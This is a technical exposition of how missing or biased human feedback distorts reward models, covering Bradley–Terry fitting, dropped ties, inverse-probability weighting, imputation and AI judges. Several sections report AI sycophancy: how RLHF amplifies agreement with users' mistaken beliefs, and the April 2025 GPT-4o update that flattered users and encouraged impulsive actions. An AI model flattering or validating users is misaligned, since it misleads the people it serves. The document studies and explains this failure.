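Pairwise choices are safer when labelling depends only on which two responses the annotator sees. The labels are then missing at random, so a correct preference model still converges to the right scores. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) show why in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* They split the expected Bradley–Terry loss into a constant and an average, over the pairs that people compared, of the distance between the true choice probability and the model's. If a set of scores matches every true probability, all those distances are zero, so those scores minimise the loss however often each pair appears.

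The compared pairs need to connect the responses. If annotators compare a with b and b with c, adding the two score differences gives the gap between a and c, even though nobody compared them. That inference depends on the Bradley–Terry formula. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) doesn't use such scores, so it has to assume that every pair of models has some chance of being selected, in addition to assuming that labels are missing at random. A developer can guarantee the first condition by choosing some pairs at random.

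An uneven selection of pairs still reduces precision. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (Ge, Tang and colleagues, 2023) shows that, when the model is correct, the extra prediction loss of maximum likelihood is of the order of Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹)/n. Here n is the number of labels, I_S measures how much information a typical labelled case gives about each of the model's parameters, and I_T measures the same for a typical case of interest. Suppose a model has one parameter for coding and one for travel, each label is equally informative about its own topic, and the developer cares about both topics equally. If 90% of the labels concern coding, the trace is 0.5/0.9 + 0.5/0.1 = 5.6, whereas an even split would give 2. The developer therefore needs 2.8 times as many labels with the uneven split to reach the same accuracy. Ge and colleagues also prove that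 no other method can improve on maximum likelihood here by more than a constant factor.

Pukdee and colleagues used real data to test how much coverage matters. They trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets, and measured how often each model agreed with a stronger reward model on test pairs from UltraFeedback, one of the four. Their measure of connectivity is low when the training pairs provide little information about the score differences that matter in the test set.

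| Training data | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Size of learned score gaps | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 3.3 | 10.8 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.9 | 10.5 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 15.1 | 8.8 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 9.0 | 11.3 | 82.2% |

The first two datasets focus on safety, and the models trained on them did worst. But the datasets also differ in who labelled them and how, so coverage may not explain the whole difference. SHP had the best connectivity but came second, which Pukdee and colleagues attribute to its smaller score gaps.

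When the Bradley–Terry formula is wrong, the choice of pairs affects the fitted scores as well as their precision. Suppose three equal groups of people rank three responses, from best to worst, as a, b, c; b, c, a; and c, a, b. Two-thirds of people then prefer a to b, two-thirds prefer b to c, and two-thirds prefer c to a. If annotators compare all three pairs equally often, the fitted scores are equal. If they compare only a with b and b with c, the fitted gap is log 2 for each pair, so a scores log 4 higher than c, and the model predicts that 80% of people prefer a to c, when only 33% do. Leaving out a different pair would give a different response the highest score.

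Near-duplicates can have a similar effect. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, study the standard fit with a small penalty on large scores. When annotators compare every pair equally often, this fit ranks responses by their average share of wins. If we add a lightly reworded copy of b to the example above, response a gains another opponent that it usually beats. Its average win rate against the others rises from 50% to 56%, and it moves into first place even though the annotators' preferences haven't changed. Language models often produce several versions of nearly the same answer, so a developer can skew the scores this way by accident. Procaccia and colleagues propose giving near-duplicates less weight. Weighting by the chance of labelling, the subject of the next section, addresses the more general problem.

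A larger dataset does not fix a wrong formula for preferences. In a simulation by Pukdee and colleagues with 131,072 comparisons, the average error in the predicted choice probabilities was 2.8 percentage points when the preferences followed the Bradley–Terry model and 6.6 points when they did not.

### When labelling depends on the choice

The log-odds formula also applies to pairs of responses if Y = 1 means that the first response wins. The fitted score gap then equals the true gap plus log(e₁/e₀). Suppose users submit their choice 30% of the time when the longer response wins and 15% of the time when the shorter one wins. If two responses are equally good, the recorded odds will be 2 to 1 in favour of the longer one, and its fitted score will be log 2 ≈ 0.69 points higher.

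This error can be impossible to detect from the labelled data. Let g(a) be the chance that a user submits a choice when response a wins, and assume that it depends only on the winner. The submitted choices then still follow the Bradley–Terry formula, but with the score r(a) + log g(a) in place of r(a), so the gap between a and b shifts by log g(a) − log g(b). A reward model could predict submitted choices, including held-out ones, as well as any model can and still be wrong about what people prefer.

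### Dropped ties

A developer who discards ties is choosing which comparisons to keep based on the judgements themselves. Whether this distorts the scores depends on how people decide to call a tie. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) compares two classic models of ties. Both give each response a strength λ, the exponential of its score.

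Davidson's model, from 1970, starts from the principle that the ratio of the two win probabilities should equal the ratio of the strengths. Ties become more common as the strengths get closer, to a degree that ν controls:

P(a wins) = λ_a / (λ_a + λ_b + ν√(λ_a λ_b)).

The chance that a wins and the chance that b wins have the same denominator, which cancels when the developer removes the ties. Then a wins a fraction λ_a/(λ_a + λ_b) of the remaining choices. This is the Bradley–Terry formula, so dropping ties wastes data but does not bias the scores.

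Rao and Kupper's model, from 1967, assumes that people cannot perceive small differences. They call a tie whenever the difference they feel is below a threshold. As *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026) writes it, with κ ≥ 1 for the threshold,

P(a wins) = λ_a / (λ_a + κλ_b).

If a has strength 2, b has strength 1 and κ = 2, then a wins 2/4 = 50% of the time, b wins 1/5 = 20%, and the other 30% are ties. Once the developer drops the ties, a wins 50 of the remaining 70 choices, or 71%, compared with 67% under the Bradley–Terry model for the same strengths.

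If nobody could call a tie, 67% of people would choose a and 33% would choose b. When ties are allowed, three-quarters of those who lean towards a feel enough of a difference to choose it (50/67), but only three-fifths of those who lean towards b do (20/33). The ratio e₁/e₀ is therefore 1.25, which by the log-odds formula adds an excess of 0.22 to the true score gap of 0.69. The excess grows with the gap but never exceeds log κ.

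Forcing people to choose may cause the opposite error. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, assume that Rao and Kupper's model is right and that people who see no difference pick at random. Half of the 30% who would have called a tie then choose a, giving it 65% of the choices and shrinking the gap. Which assumption is closer to the truth depends on whether people with only a faint preference follow it when pressed or pick at random. Recording ties lets a developer compare the models, which is hard to do after discarding the ties.

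Chen and colleagues note that Meta discarded pairs with similar responses before training its Llama 3 models with DPO. Their own experiments suggest a reason, since adding near-ties to ordinary DPO, with the marginally better response marked as the winner, made models worse at translation and summarisation. Adding the same pairs as explicit ties, under either tie model, avoided this decline and kept the policy closer to its starting point. The ties came from small differences in automatic scores, not from people who declined to choose, so the experiments do not show which tie model describes human ties better.

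### How optimisation enlarges the error

A biased approval rate makes a report inaccurate, but a biased reward model also affects the policy, because training changes the policy to produce more of whatever the reward model overrates.

In the example of blunt and flattering answers, suppose the starting policy gives half its answers in each style and the scores differ only by flattery's false lead of log 2.5. Training multiplies the odds of flattery by 2.5^(1/β), where β is again the strength of the penalty, so the same scoring error has a larger effect when a smaller β allows stronger optimisation. Flattering answers rise from 50% to 71% with β = 1, to 86% with β = 0.5, and to 98% with β = 0.25.

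Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove the general result. Sycophancy here means agreeing with a user's mistaken belief. Let p be the share of the starting policy's answers to a prompt that do so, and let m₁ and m₀ be the averages of exp(r/β) over the agreeing and the correcting answers. The best policy under the reward raises the share of agreeing answers by

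p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z.

If the starting policy never agrees with the mistake, p is zero and there is no sycophancy to amplify. When β is small, the averages also give great weight to extreme scores, so a few agreeing answers with very high scores can increase sycophancy even if answers that correct the mistake score better on average.

A developer can also use a reward model without further training, by generating N answers and showing the user the highest-scoring one. Even a tiny scoring error can then have a large effect, because only the order of the scores matters. If 10% of a model's answers flatter the user and flattery alone decides the order, the highest-scoring of 16 answers will be flattering 81% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁶).

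Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement with a user who is wrong. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, generated 64 responses to each that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on about 30–40% of the prompts. Choosing the best of N answers increased sycophancy on those prompts and reduced it on the others, as the theory predicts. Shapira and colleagues attribute the bias to raters' preferences, not to missing labels. But the theorem about optimisation takes the reward as given, so it applies whatever caused the error.

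When labels are missing, the reward model can also be wrong about kinds of response that no annotator compared. Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026), in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, argue that a policy trained against such a model favors the responses the model overrates, which amplifies the model's errors instead of averaging over them. They use this tendency to look for the errors with a Stackelberg game, in which one player moves first and the other responds. One language model, the Leader, answers a prompt, and a second, the Follower, sees that answer and writes an alternative. Five preference models then estimate which answer people would prefer. The Follower tries to make these estimates disagree as much as possible, while the Leader tries to keep them in agreement.

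Formenti and colleagues prove that the game has exactly one equilibrium when a penalty keeps each player close to its starting policy. The Follower's best strategy multiplies the starting probability of each alternative by exp(V/τ) and rescales, where V is the variance of the five estimates and τ is the strength of the penalty. This has the same form as the best policy in RLHF, with disagreement in place of reward. The Leader's strategy shifts probability away from answers for which the Follower can find alternatives with high disagreement.

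In Formenti and colleagues' experiments, a language model supplied the "true" preferences. On 37,614 comparisons that the five models had not seen, their average prediction was right 92.0% of the time in the tenth of cases where they disagreed least, and 59.4% in the tenth where they disagreed most. Training the two players raised the share of comparisons with both high disagreement and a wrong prediction from 4.4% to 9.6%. Errors became less common overall, as the five models were wrong on 34.3% of the untrained players' comparisons and 19.4% of the trained players'. The game therefore makes errors easier to find, which could help a developer decide what to label next, but it does not measure how much ordinary training would exploit them. The models were small, and the researchers have not yet tested whether correcting the errors makes a preference model more robust.

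This search would also miss errors that all five models share. The models disagree where labels are scarce because nothing forces them to the same answer. But if labels are missing not at random, all five learn from the same skewed sample. Trained on the ratings of blunt and flattering answers described above, they would all wrongly score flattering answers above blunt ones. Formenti and colleagues acknowledge that their models may agree on a wrong preference.

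### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. It wrote in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". On 2 May it published a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*.

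The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone. One was an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes user feedback probably amplified the shift, since such feedback can favor agreeable answers. In some cases the model's memory of earlier conversations made the sycophancy worse, though the company had no evidence that it did so generally.

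OpenAI's checks did not stop the release. Its offline evaluations generally looked good, but none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy. A trial with a small group of users also went well. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response, a decision it later called wrong. Such trials rely partly on thumbs ratings, the same kind of data used for the new reward. If those ratings favoured agreeable answers, they would have made the updated model look better in the trial too.

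OpenAI's account does not establish that missing labels were the cause. Users who rate an agreeable answer highly may simply like it, in which case a complete set of ratings would have had the same effect. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that sycophancy is worse when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the response, since someone who holds a mistaken belief may prefer an answer that shares it. ChatGPT's thumbs ratings come from the people who wrote the prompts. Users may also have seldom marked down bad answers that agreed with them, as in the invented example, or the new balance between reward signals may have mattered more than either. Distinguishing these explanations would require judgements of a random sample of the answers that users left unrated, and OpenAI's account includes none.

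## Weighting labels by their chance of being observed

If users label 1% of the outputs of some kind, each of those labels can stand in for a hundred outputs. Inverse-probability weighting (also called inverse propensity scoring) applies this idea to the whole log by dividing the loss on each labelled output by its labelling probability, e(X). Let ℓ(X, Y) be the loss on one output, such as the Bradley–Terry loss on a pair of responses. The developer wants to minimise the average of ℓ over all N outputs, but can compute it only for the labelled ones. The weighted loss is

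(1/N) Σ Sᵢ · ℓ(Xᵢ, Yᵢ) / e(Xᵢ).

Unlabelled outputs add nothing to the sum because S = 0 for them. An analyst who wants to estimate an approval rate instead of training a model can replace ℓ with Y.

### Why the weights work

If labels are missing at random and overlap holds, the weighted loss has the same expectation as the loss on complete data:

E[ S · ℓ(X, Y) / e(X) ] = E[ P(S = 1 | X, Y) · ℓ(X, Y) / e(X) ]

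= E[ ℓ(X, Y) ].

The first line averages over whether the output gets a label, with the output and the judgement held fixed. The second line uses MAR, which makes P(S = 1 | X, Y) equal to e(X), so the two cancel. Overlap rules out division by zero. *Going Beyond Popularity and Positivity Bias* (2024) gives the same argument for users' ratings of items in a catalogue.

Without MAR, the cancellation fails. In the running example, the analyst can estimate only one labelling probability, 4.4%, so every label gets the same weight, 22.7. The 14 thumbs-up then count as 318 satisfactory answers, which gives the crude rate of 32% again. Dividing the 14 thumbs-up by 2%, the true labelling probability for satisfactory answers, would give the correct count of 700, but the log does not contain that probability.

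### A worked example

Suppose a chatbot gives 400 coding answers, of which 80% are good, and 600 casual chat answers, of which 50% are good. Users label 10% of the coding answers and 1% of the chat answers, regardless of whether they think an answer is good.

| | Answers | Good answers | Labels | Thumbs-up | Weight per label | Weighted thumbs-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 400 | 320 | 40 | 32 | 10 | 320 |
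| Chat | 600 | 300 | 6 | 3 | 100 | 300 |
| Total | 1,000 | 620 | 46 | 35 | | 620 |

The raw approval rate is 35/46, or 76%. Weighting gives 620/1,000, or 62%, which is the true rate.

*Post-stratification*, the method used earlier for the coding and travel answers, gives the same answer. It averages the groups' approval rates according to their shares of all outputs: 0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 50% = 62%. The two methods agree whenever the analyst sets e to each group's actual labelling rate, because the weights in a group then add up to the group's size. Weighting is more general because e can also come from a model with many variables, including continuous ones.

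### When a few labels carry most of the weight

The six chat labels carry 60% of the total weight. If one of the three users who liked a chat answer had disliked it, the estimate would have dropped from 62% to 52%.

An output with judgement Y contributes S · Y/e to the sum, and this contribution has variance Y² · (1 − e)/e. The factor (1 − e)/e is 9 for a coding answer and 99 for a chat answer. Summing the variances over the 620 good answers gives a standard error of 18 percentage points. Another common measure is the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², where w is the weight of each label. Here it is about 16, so the 46 labels are about as informative as 16 equally weighted ones.

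Part of this noise arises because the number of labels varies by chance. Suppose 12 chat answers get labels instead of six, and seven of those labels are positive. The weighted thumbs-up then total 320 + 700 = 1,020 out of 1,000 answers, an impossible approval rate of 102%. *Self-normalised* weighting divides by the total weight of the labels, now 1,600, instead of by N, and gives an estimate of 64%. Post-stratification uses the labelling rate that occurred in chat, 2%, and gives 67%. Self-normalising cuts the standard error in this example to about 13 points but introduces a small bias that disappears as labels accumulate.

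Another remedy, *clipping*, caps the weights. This reduces the influence of rare labels but pulls the estimate back towards the raw rate. The table shows the example with several caps, using self-normalised weights. The typical error (root mean square) combines bias and noise.

| Largest weight allowed | Average estimate | Typical error, 46 labels | Typical error, 460 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 62% | 13 points | 4 points |
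| 50 | 67% | 11 points | 6 points |
| 30 | 71% | 12 points | 9 points |
| 10 | 76% | 15 points | 14 points |

With 46 labels, a cap of 50 is slightly better than no cap. With ten times as many, the same cap is worse than no cap, because more labels reduce the noise but not the bias. A developer who caps the weights should therefore raise the cap as the number of labels grows.

### What weighting changes in a reward model

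Under MAR, a correct reward model learns the right scores without weights, which would only add noise.

Weights change the fitted scores when the model is wrong. In the earlier example of circular preferences, a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, each by two to one. Suppose annotators compare a with b 1,000 times, b with c 1,000 times, but c with a only 100 times. The unweighted Bradley–Terry fit puts a well above c and predicts that 74% of people prefer a to c. If each comparison of c with a counts ten times, the three scores come out equal and the prediction is 50%. The true figure is 33%, which no set of Bradley–Terry scores can match along with the other two proportions, but the weighted fit does give the scores that equal numbers of comparisons for each pair would have produced.

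The weights can also lose their effect in a very large network. If the network can fit every labelled output almost perfectly, it can drive every term of the loss close to zero, whatever the weights. Stopping training early or penalising large scores prevents such a close fit, so the weights have an effect again.

### From surveys to recommender systems

The method comes from survey sampling. *CAB* (2018), a paper on evaluating decision rules from logged data, credits it to a 1952 paper by Horvitz and Thompson. A survey statistician who chooses to interview one in ten city households and one in a hundred rural households knows both probabilities exactly. *CAB* points out that operators of online systems are often in a similar position, because they control what the system shows and can record the probabilities. A developer who sends a random 10% of coding answers and 1% of chat answers to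 annotators also has exact weights, as long as those percentages are recorded.

The problem is harder for search engines, because the user decides what to look at. *Model-based Unbiased Learning to Rank* (2022) describes the usual assumption that a person clicks on a result only after examining it and finding it relevant. If people examine the top result 90% of the time and the fifth result 30% of the time, a click on the fifth should count three times as much as a click on the top result.

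In recommender systems, users also choose which items to rate. Schnabel and colleagues brought weighting to this field in *Recommendations as Treatments* (2016). According to *A Survey on Causal Inference* (2020), each user-item pair in their approach has its own probability of appearing in the data, and training minimizes the weighted error of the predicted ratings. The survey lists later work on the method's variance and on sparse data, including doubly robust estimators, which combine weights with predicted labels.

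Recommender systems also provided early evidence against MAR. In *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption*, Marlin, Zemel and colleagues (2012) collected ratings of randomly chosen songs from users of an online radio service. These ratings differed markedly from the ratings of songs that users chose themselves. Many users also reported that their opinion of a song affected whether they rated it. Weights based only on recorded facts about the user and the song would not fully correct for this effect.

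### Estimating the labelling probability

When users decide what to label, the developer has to estimate e(X), usually by fitting a model that predicts S from X. This requires the unlabelled outputs as well as the labelled ones.

An error in the developer's estimate of e biases the result. If the estimate is ê, outputs of kind X count for e/ê times as much as they should. Suppose the developer believes users label 2% of chat answers when they really label 1%. The chat answers then count for half as much as they should, and the self-normalised estimate rises from 62% to 67%.

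The developer can check for such errors by comparing the weighted labelled outputs with the full log. If 60% of all answers are chat, chat should make up about 60% of the weight, and the same should hold for languages, answer lengths and anything else the log records. An estimate of 2% would give chat a share of 43%, which would reveal the mistake. The check cannot test MAR, because the weighted sample may match the log on every recorded feature and still contain too many dissatisfied users.

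A more accurate model of labelling doesn't always give a better estimate. Suppose half the chat users are on phones, where the rating button is hard to find. Phone users label 0.2% of answers and laptop users label 1.8%, but the two groups have the same opinions. A model that includes the device predicts labelling much better, and it changes the weight of each label from 100 to 500 for phone users and 56 for laptop users. This nearly triples the noise from the chat answers and removes no bias. The weights should account for variables that affect both labelling and judgement, but variables that affect only labelling are best left out.

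### Overlap in free text

Unlike a wine that a shop sells many times, a long chatbot answer almost never recurs. A particular text usually appears in the log once, with or without a label, so its own record isn't enough to estimate its probability of being labelled.

The developer does know how likely each policy is to produce each text. In principle, the developer could therefore reweight labels on the old policy's answers to represent a new policy, by multiplying each label by the answer's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. But small differences compound over a long text. If the new policy gives each of the 200 tokens (words or pieces of words) in an answer a probability 5% higher than the old policy did, the ratio is 1.05²⁰⁰, or about 17,000, and the label on that one answer could outweigh all the others in the log.

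In practice, developers have to weight by features of the text, such as topic, length, tone and language, or by a numerical summary from a language model. Labels must then be missing at random given those features, and overlap requires every combination of features, rather than every text, to have some chance of being labelled. Adding features makes it more plausible that labels are missing at random, because the features account for more of what influences users, but it also makes overlap harder to achieve. If the developer divides the 600 chat answers into 60 groups by tone, length and language, the six labels can cover at most six groups. A model of labelling obscures the gaps by using information from neighbouring groups, which is reasonable only if people judge the answers in those groups alike.

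Gaps in overlap can make two very different reward models fit the labels equally well. Suppose the longer response is also the more accurate one in every labelled pair, and annotators choose it 90% of the time. To fit these labels, a reward model must score that response log 9, or about 2.2 points, higher, but it can divide those points between length and accuracy in any way. If the longer response in a new pair is the less accurate one, a model that rewards only length predicts that 90% of people will choose it, while a model that rewards only accuracy predicts 10%. If one labelled pair in a hundred breaks the pattern, the developer can give such pairs more weight, though this makes the estimates noisier. If none does, weighting cannot help, however many pairs annotators label.

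The person judging also matters when different people ask different things. Suppose 80% of expert programmers and 30% of beginners prefer terse answers to coding questions, and experts supply 90% of the labels. Then 75% of the labels favour terse answers. If half of future users are beginners, the right figure is 55%. Weighting each group's labels to match its share of future users recovers this figure, as long as the log records experience and includes some labels from beginners. If the log has no coding questions from beginners, perhaps because the current model is too hard for them to use, their preferences about code remain unknown.

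### Weighting noisy feedback: CausalRM

In *CausalRM*, Wang, Pan and colleagues (2026) apply weighting to the clicks, copies and upvotes that users leave in ordinary use. They identify two problems with this data. Users make mistakes, so the recorded feedback may differ from what they prefer, and they tend to give feedback on responses they feel strongly about.

The method begins with the mistakes. It models how errors arise and replaces the ordinary loss with one that has the same value, on average, as the loss on error-free labels. The standard correction for flipped labels shows how this can work. Let ρ₁ be the chance that a satisfied user's feedback is recorded as negative, and ρ₀ the chance that a dissatisfied user's is recorded as positive. With ℓ₊ and ℓ₋ for the losses on a true positive and a true negative label, a recorded positive gets the loss

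( (1 − ρ₀) · ℓ₊ − ρ₁ · ℓ₋ ) / (1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁),

and a recorded negative gets the mirror image. If ρ₁ is 10% and ρ₀ is 20%, each recorded positive counts as 1.14 positives minus 0.14 negatives, and each recorded negative counts as 1.29 negatives minus 0.29 positives. Suppose 70% of users are satisfied. The log then shows 69% positive feedback, and the correction gives 0.69 × 1.14 − 0.31 × 0.29 = 0.70, as it should.

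CausalRM then estimates each response's propensity, the probability that a user gives feedback on it, and trains the reward model on the corrected loss divided by that propensity. It makes sense to correct the loss first because weighting would otherwise magnify the effect of mistaken labels. In the example of coding and chat answers, one accidental thumbs-up on a chat answer would count as a hundred good answers. The correction removes such errors only on average, so a single mistake with a large weight can still distort the reward model.

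Wang, Pan and colleagues tested the reward models on three public collections of rated responses: HelpSteer, UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF. They also used the reward models to train language models, and report gains of 49.2% on WildGuardMix and 32.7% on HarmBench, two benchmarks that test how safely a model handles harmful requests. The safety score on WildGuardMix was 0.865, so if the 49.2% is a relative gain on that score, the weaker model scored about 0.58.

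These results support the corrections as a whole, but they don't establish that weighting solves the second problem. Whether people give feedback can depend on how strongly they feel, which is part of the judgement itself. Suppose only people with strong feelings give feedback, and one in ten of them does so. If 40% of those who approve of a response and 80% of those who disapprove feel strongly, the labelling probabilities are 4% and 8%. The labels are then missing not at random unless the text of the response predicts who will feel strongly. Weighting by a propensity estimated from the text corrects only the part of the difference that the text predicts.

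*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) also uses the name CausalRM, but for a different method. That method is meant to separate the features that should determine a reward from irrelevant ones, such as length and sycophantic phrasing. It does not weight labels by their chance of being observed.

### A test of weighting on its own

In *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) propose another method but also test plain inverse-probability weighting. They took the same three collections and kept only some of the positive judgements in the training data. They then compared each reward model's predictions with the complete labels in a test set. The table gives R², the share of the variation in the true labels that the model explains.

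| Collection | No correction | Weighting |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.118 | 0.055 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.146 | 0.148 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.554 | 0.591 |

Weighting helped a little on PKU-SafeRLHF. It may help more than the table suggests, because the squared errors printed beside these figures imply values of about 0.20 on UltraFeedback and 0.70 on PKU-SafeRLHF. Weighting clearly hurt on HelpSteer, where the figures and the squared errors agree.

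The experiment tested weighting when its assumptions fail, which may be the normal case for copies and clicks. The simulated users' chance of giving feedback depended on their true preference, which violates MAR. Both versions also treated every unlabelled response as a bad one, and weighting does not correct that mistake.

In the same experiments, with one of the language models, a doubly robust reward model improved the safety score by 5.6% on HarmBench and 6.9% on WildGuardMix over an uncorrected one. CausalRM's gains were much larger, but percentage gains depend on the starting score. The uncorrected model already scored 0.77 on WildGuardMix, so even a perfect score would have been a gain of only 31%.

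### Weighting comparisons

With pairwise choices, the weight depends on the chance that a person compares two particular items. Chen, Fuh and Tsai (2026), in *Learning Preference from Observed Rankings*, estimate this chance for customers of an online wine shop in Taiwan. They assume that a customer can compare two kinds of wine only after considering both, and that the chance of considering both is the product of the chances of considering each. If customers consider one kind 50% of the time and another 10% of the time, the pair has a probability of 5% and a weight of 1/0.05, or 20. If they consider each kind 10% of the time, the weight is 100.

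The product rule greatly reduces the number of quantities to estimate. A thousand items form almost 500,000 pairs, and most occur too rarely to measure their frequency directly. Chen, Fuh and Tsai instead model each item's probability as a logistic function of its recorded attributes, and choose the coefficients that best explain how often each pair appears. They then fit a logistic preference model with weighted comparisons. To save computation, the training algorithm draws comparisons at random in proportion to their weights and treats each draw as an unweighted example.

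The data cover 311,089 transactions by 23,721 customers between 2021 and 2024. The shop did not record which wines customers looked at, so the researchers inferred comparisons from purchases. If a customer bought one kind of wine and not another, the researchers recorded a preference for the first.

This definition does not fit the model of selection. A pair enters the data when the customer buys exactly one of the two wines, which depends on the customer's tastes as well as on what they saw. Someone who buys a Bordeaux and has never come across a Marlborough still counts as having compared them. The frequencies also need not follow the product rule. Suppose customers buy each of two popular wines with probability 60% and each of two obscure wines with probability 2%, all independently. The popular pair then appears in the data 48% of the time, and a mixed pair appears 59.6% of the time.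 Under the product rule, the obscure pair would appear 74% of the time (0.596²/0.48), but it actually appears 4% of the time. A chatbot developer can avoid this problem because the log records which responses appeared on the user's screen.

Chen, Fuh and Tsai tested their model by recommending kinds of wine that a customer had not bought in the training data. With ten recommendations per customer, the model found 9.1% of the new kinds that customers went on to buy, compared with 7.6% for a list of the most popular wines. The top recommendation was correct 4.1% of the time, compared with 3.0% for the popular list. They did not fit the same model without weights, so the improvement may come entirely from personalisation. The test purchases also reflect what the shop displayed and promoted, so a model that correctly rated obscure wines highly would score little for recommending them to customers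 who never saw them.

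## Filling in missing labels with predictions

Imputation predicts each missing label so that the developer can use every output, whereas weighting uses the labelled outputs to represent the unlabelled ones. The developer either fits a model m(X) of the chance that a person would approve of an output of kind X or uses an AI judge, and treats the predictions as labels. The estimated approval rate is the average prediction over the whole log.

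In the earlier log of 400 coding answers and 600 chat answers, users approved of 80% of the labelled coding answers and 50% of the labelled chat answers. Filling in the rest at those rates gives 320 + 300 = 620 good answers, or 62%, the same estimate as weighting gives. The six chat labels affect the estimate as much as they did under weighting, because they determine the predictions for 600 answers.

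The predictor has to be as accurate on unlabelled outputs as on labelled ones. If the developer fits it to the labelled outputs, this requirement is the MAR assumption again. In the running example, such a predictor learns an approval rate of 32% and applies it to the 956 unrated outputs, so the estimate stays at 32%. Counting the imputed labels as real ones also makes the estimate look too certain, because it gives a standard error of 1.5 percentage points when the 44 ratings alone give 7.

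An AI judge does not learn from the users' ratings, so it can avoid their selection bias, but it makes errors of its own. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) lists three influences on judges' verdicts besides quality: the answer's position, its length, and the model family that produced it. Suppose a judge agrees with people on 90% of short answers and 70% of long ones. If 80% of the labelled answers are short, the developer measures an accuracy of 86% on them. If only 20% of the unlabelled answers are short, the judge's accuracy on those is 74%.

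Rounding the predictions to yes or no, which turns them into *pseudo-labels*, can add another error. For example, if a model correctly gives each of 600 chat answers a 60% chance of approval, rounding labels all 600 as good, although people would reject about 240 of them.

### Pseudo-labels from a reward threshold

Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback*, use pseudo-labels to train a language model on a few labelled pairs and many single responses that nobody has compared with anything. Their method, SSPO, scores each response by its average log-probability per token under the model in training. Training on the pairs raises the scores of winning responses relative to losing ones. SSPO then estimates how the scores of winners and losers are distributed, and chooses the threshold δ that minimises

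q · P(a winner scores below δ) + (1 − q) · P(a loser scores above δ),

where q is the assumed share of winners among the single responses. If winners' scores follow a normal distribution with mean 1, losers' scores one with mean −1, both have a standard deviation of 1, and q is one half, then δ is 0 and the threshold misclassifies 16% of each group.

A single response that scores above δ becomes a pseudo-winner with loss −log σ(r − δ), as if it had beaten a response with score δ. A response below δ becomes a pseudo-loser with loss −log σ(δ − r). Each loss pushes the score further from δ, so early mistakes could reinforce themselves. To limit this, SSPO starts by training on the labelled pairs alone and gradually gives the pseudo-labels more weight.

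Lee and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a threshold exists that separates every winner from every loser with high probability. With 611 pairs, a 95% guarantee and normally distributed scores of equal spread, these conditions require the mean scores of winners and losers to be about nine standard deviations apart. The theorem therefore hardly applies to the overlapping scores that the method has to sort in practice.

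The main experiments used 1% or 10% of UltraFeedback as the labelled pairs and 20,786 answers from UltraChat as the single responses. The table gives length-adjusted win rates for Mistral-7B on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo compares answers. SPA, which repeatedly labels its own new responses, was the strongest existing method in this test.

| Training method | 611 pairs | 6,113 pairs |
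|---|---|---|
| DPO on the pairs | 17.0% | 18.0% |
| SPA | 18.2% | 19.1% |
| DPO, plus imitation of every UltraChat answer | 26.5% | 29.5% |
| SSPO | 26.7% | 30.0% |

SSPO did far better than the methods that use only the pairs, but so did the third method, which treats every UltraChat answer as good and needs no threshold. The pseudo-labels added at most half a point here, so most of the gain seems to come from training on more good text. Lee and colleagues instead attribute SSPO's advantage to the preference signals it extracts from unlabelled answers. With a different model, Llama 3 8B, and 1% of the pairs, SSPO scored 14.8%, about the same as the best existing method.

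SSPO also assumes that a given score is equally good evidence of quality in labelled and unlabelled responses, because it applies a threshold learned from UltraFeedback pairs to UltraChat answers. Pairwise choices cannot guarantee this, since they determine only the differences in score between responses to the same prompt. SSPO's scores have an absolute level, but it partly reflects how predictable a text is. The starting models had already been trained on UltraChat, which may have raised the scores of its answers regardless of their quality. Lee and colleagues also set q to one half because they had no preference data for UltraChat. Half the responses in labelled pairs are winners by construction, but this need not be true of a collection of single answers. Setting q to 0.1 or 0.9 lowered Mistral's score with 6,113 pairs from 30.0% to about 26%.

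### Correcting predictions with a labelled sample

A developer can measure a judge's bias on outputs that people have labelled and subtract it. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, develop this idea for many kinds of estimate and trace the version for averages to the difference estimator in survey sampling. With f(X) for the judge's verdict, the corrected approval rate is

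average of f over all outputs + average of (Y − f) over the labelled outputs.

Suppose a judge approves of 75% of all answers. On 100 answers chosen at random for labelling, it approves of 73% and people approve of 62%. The corrected rate is 75% + (62% − 73%) = 64%. It is higher than the 62% from the human labels alone because the judge's verdicts suggest that the 100 answers were slightly worse than average.

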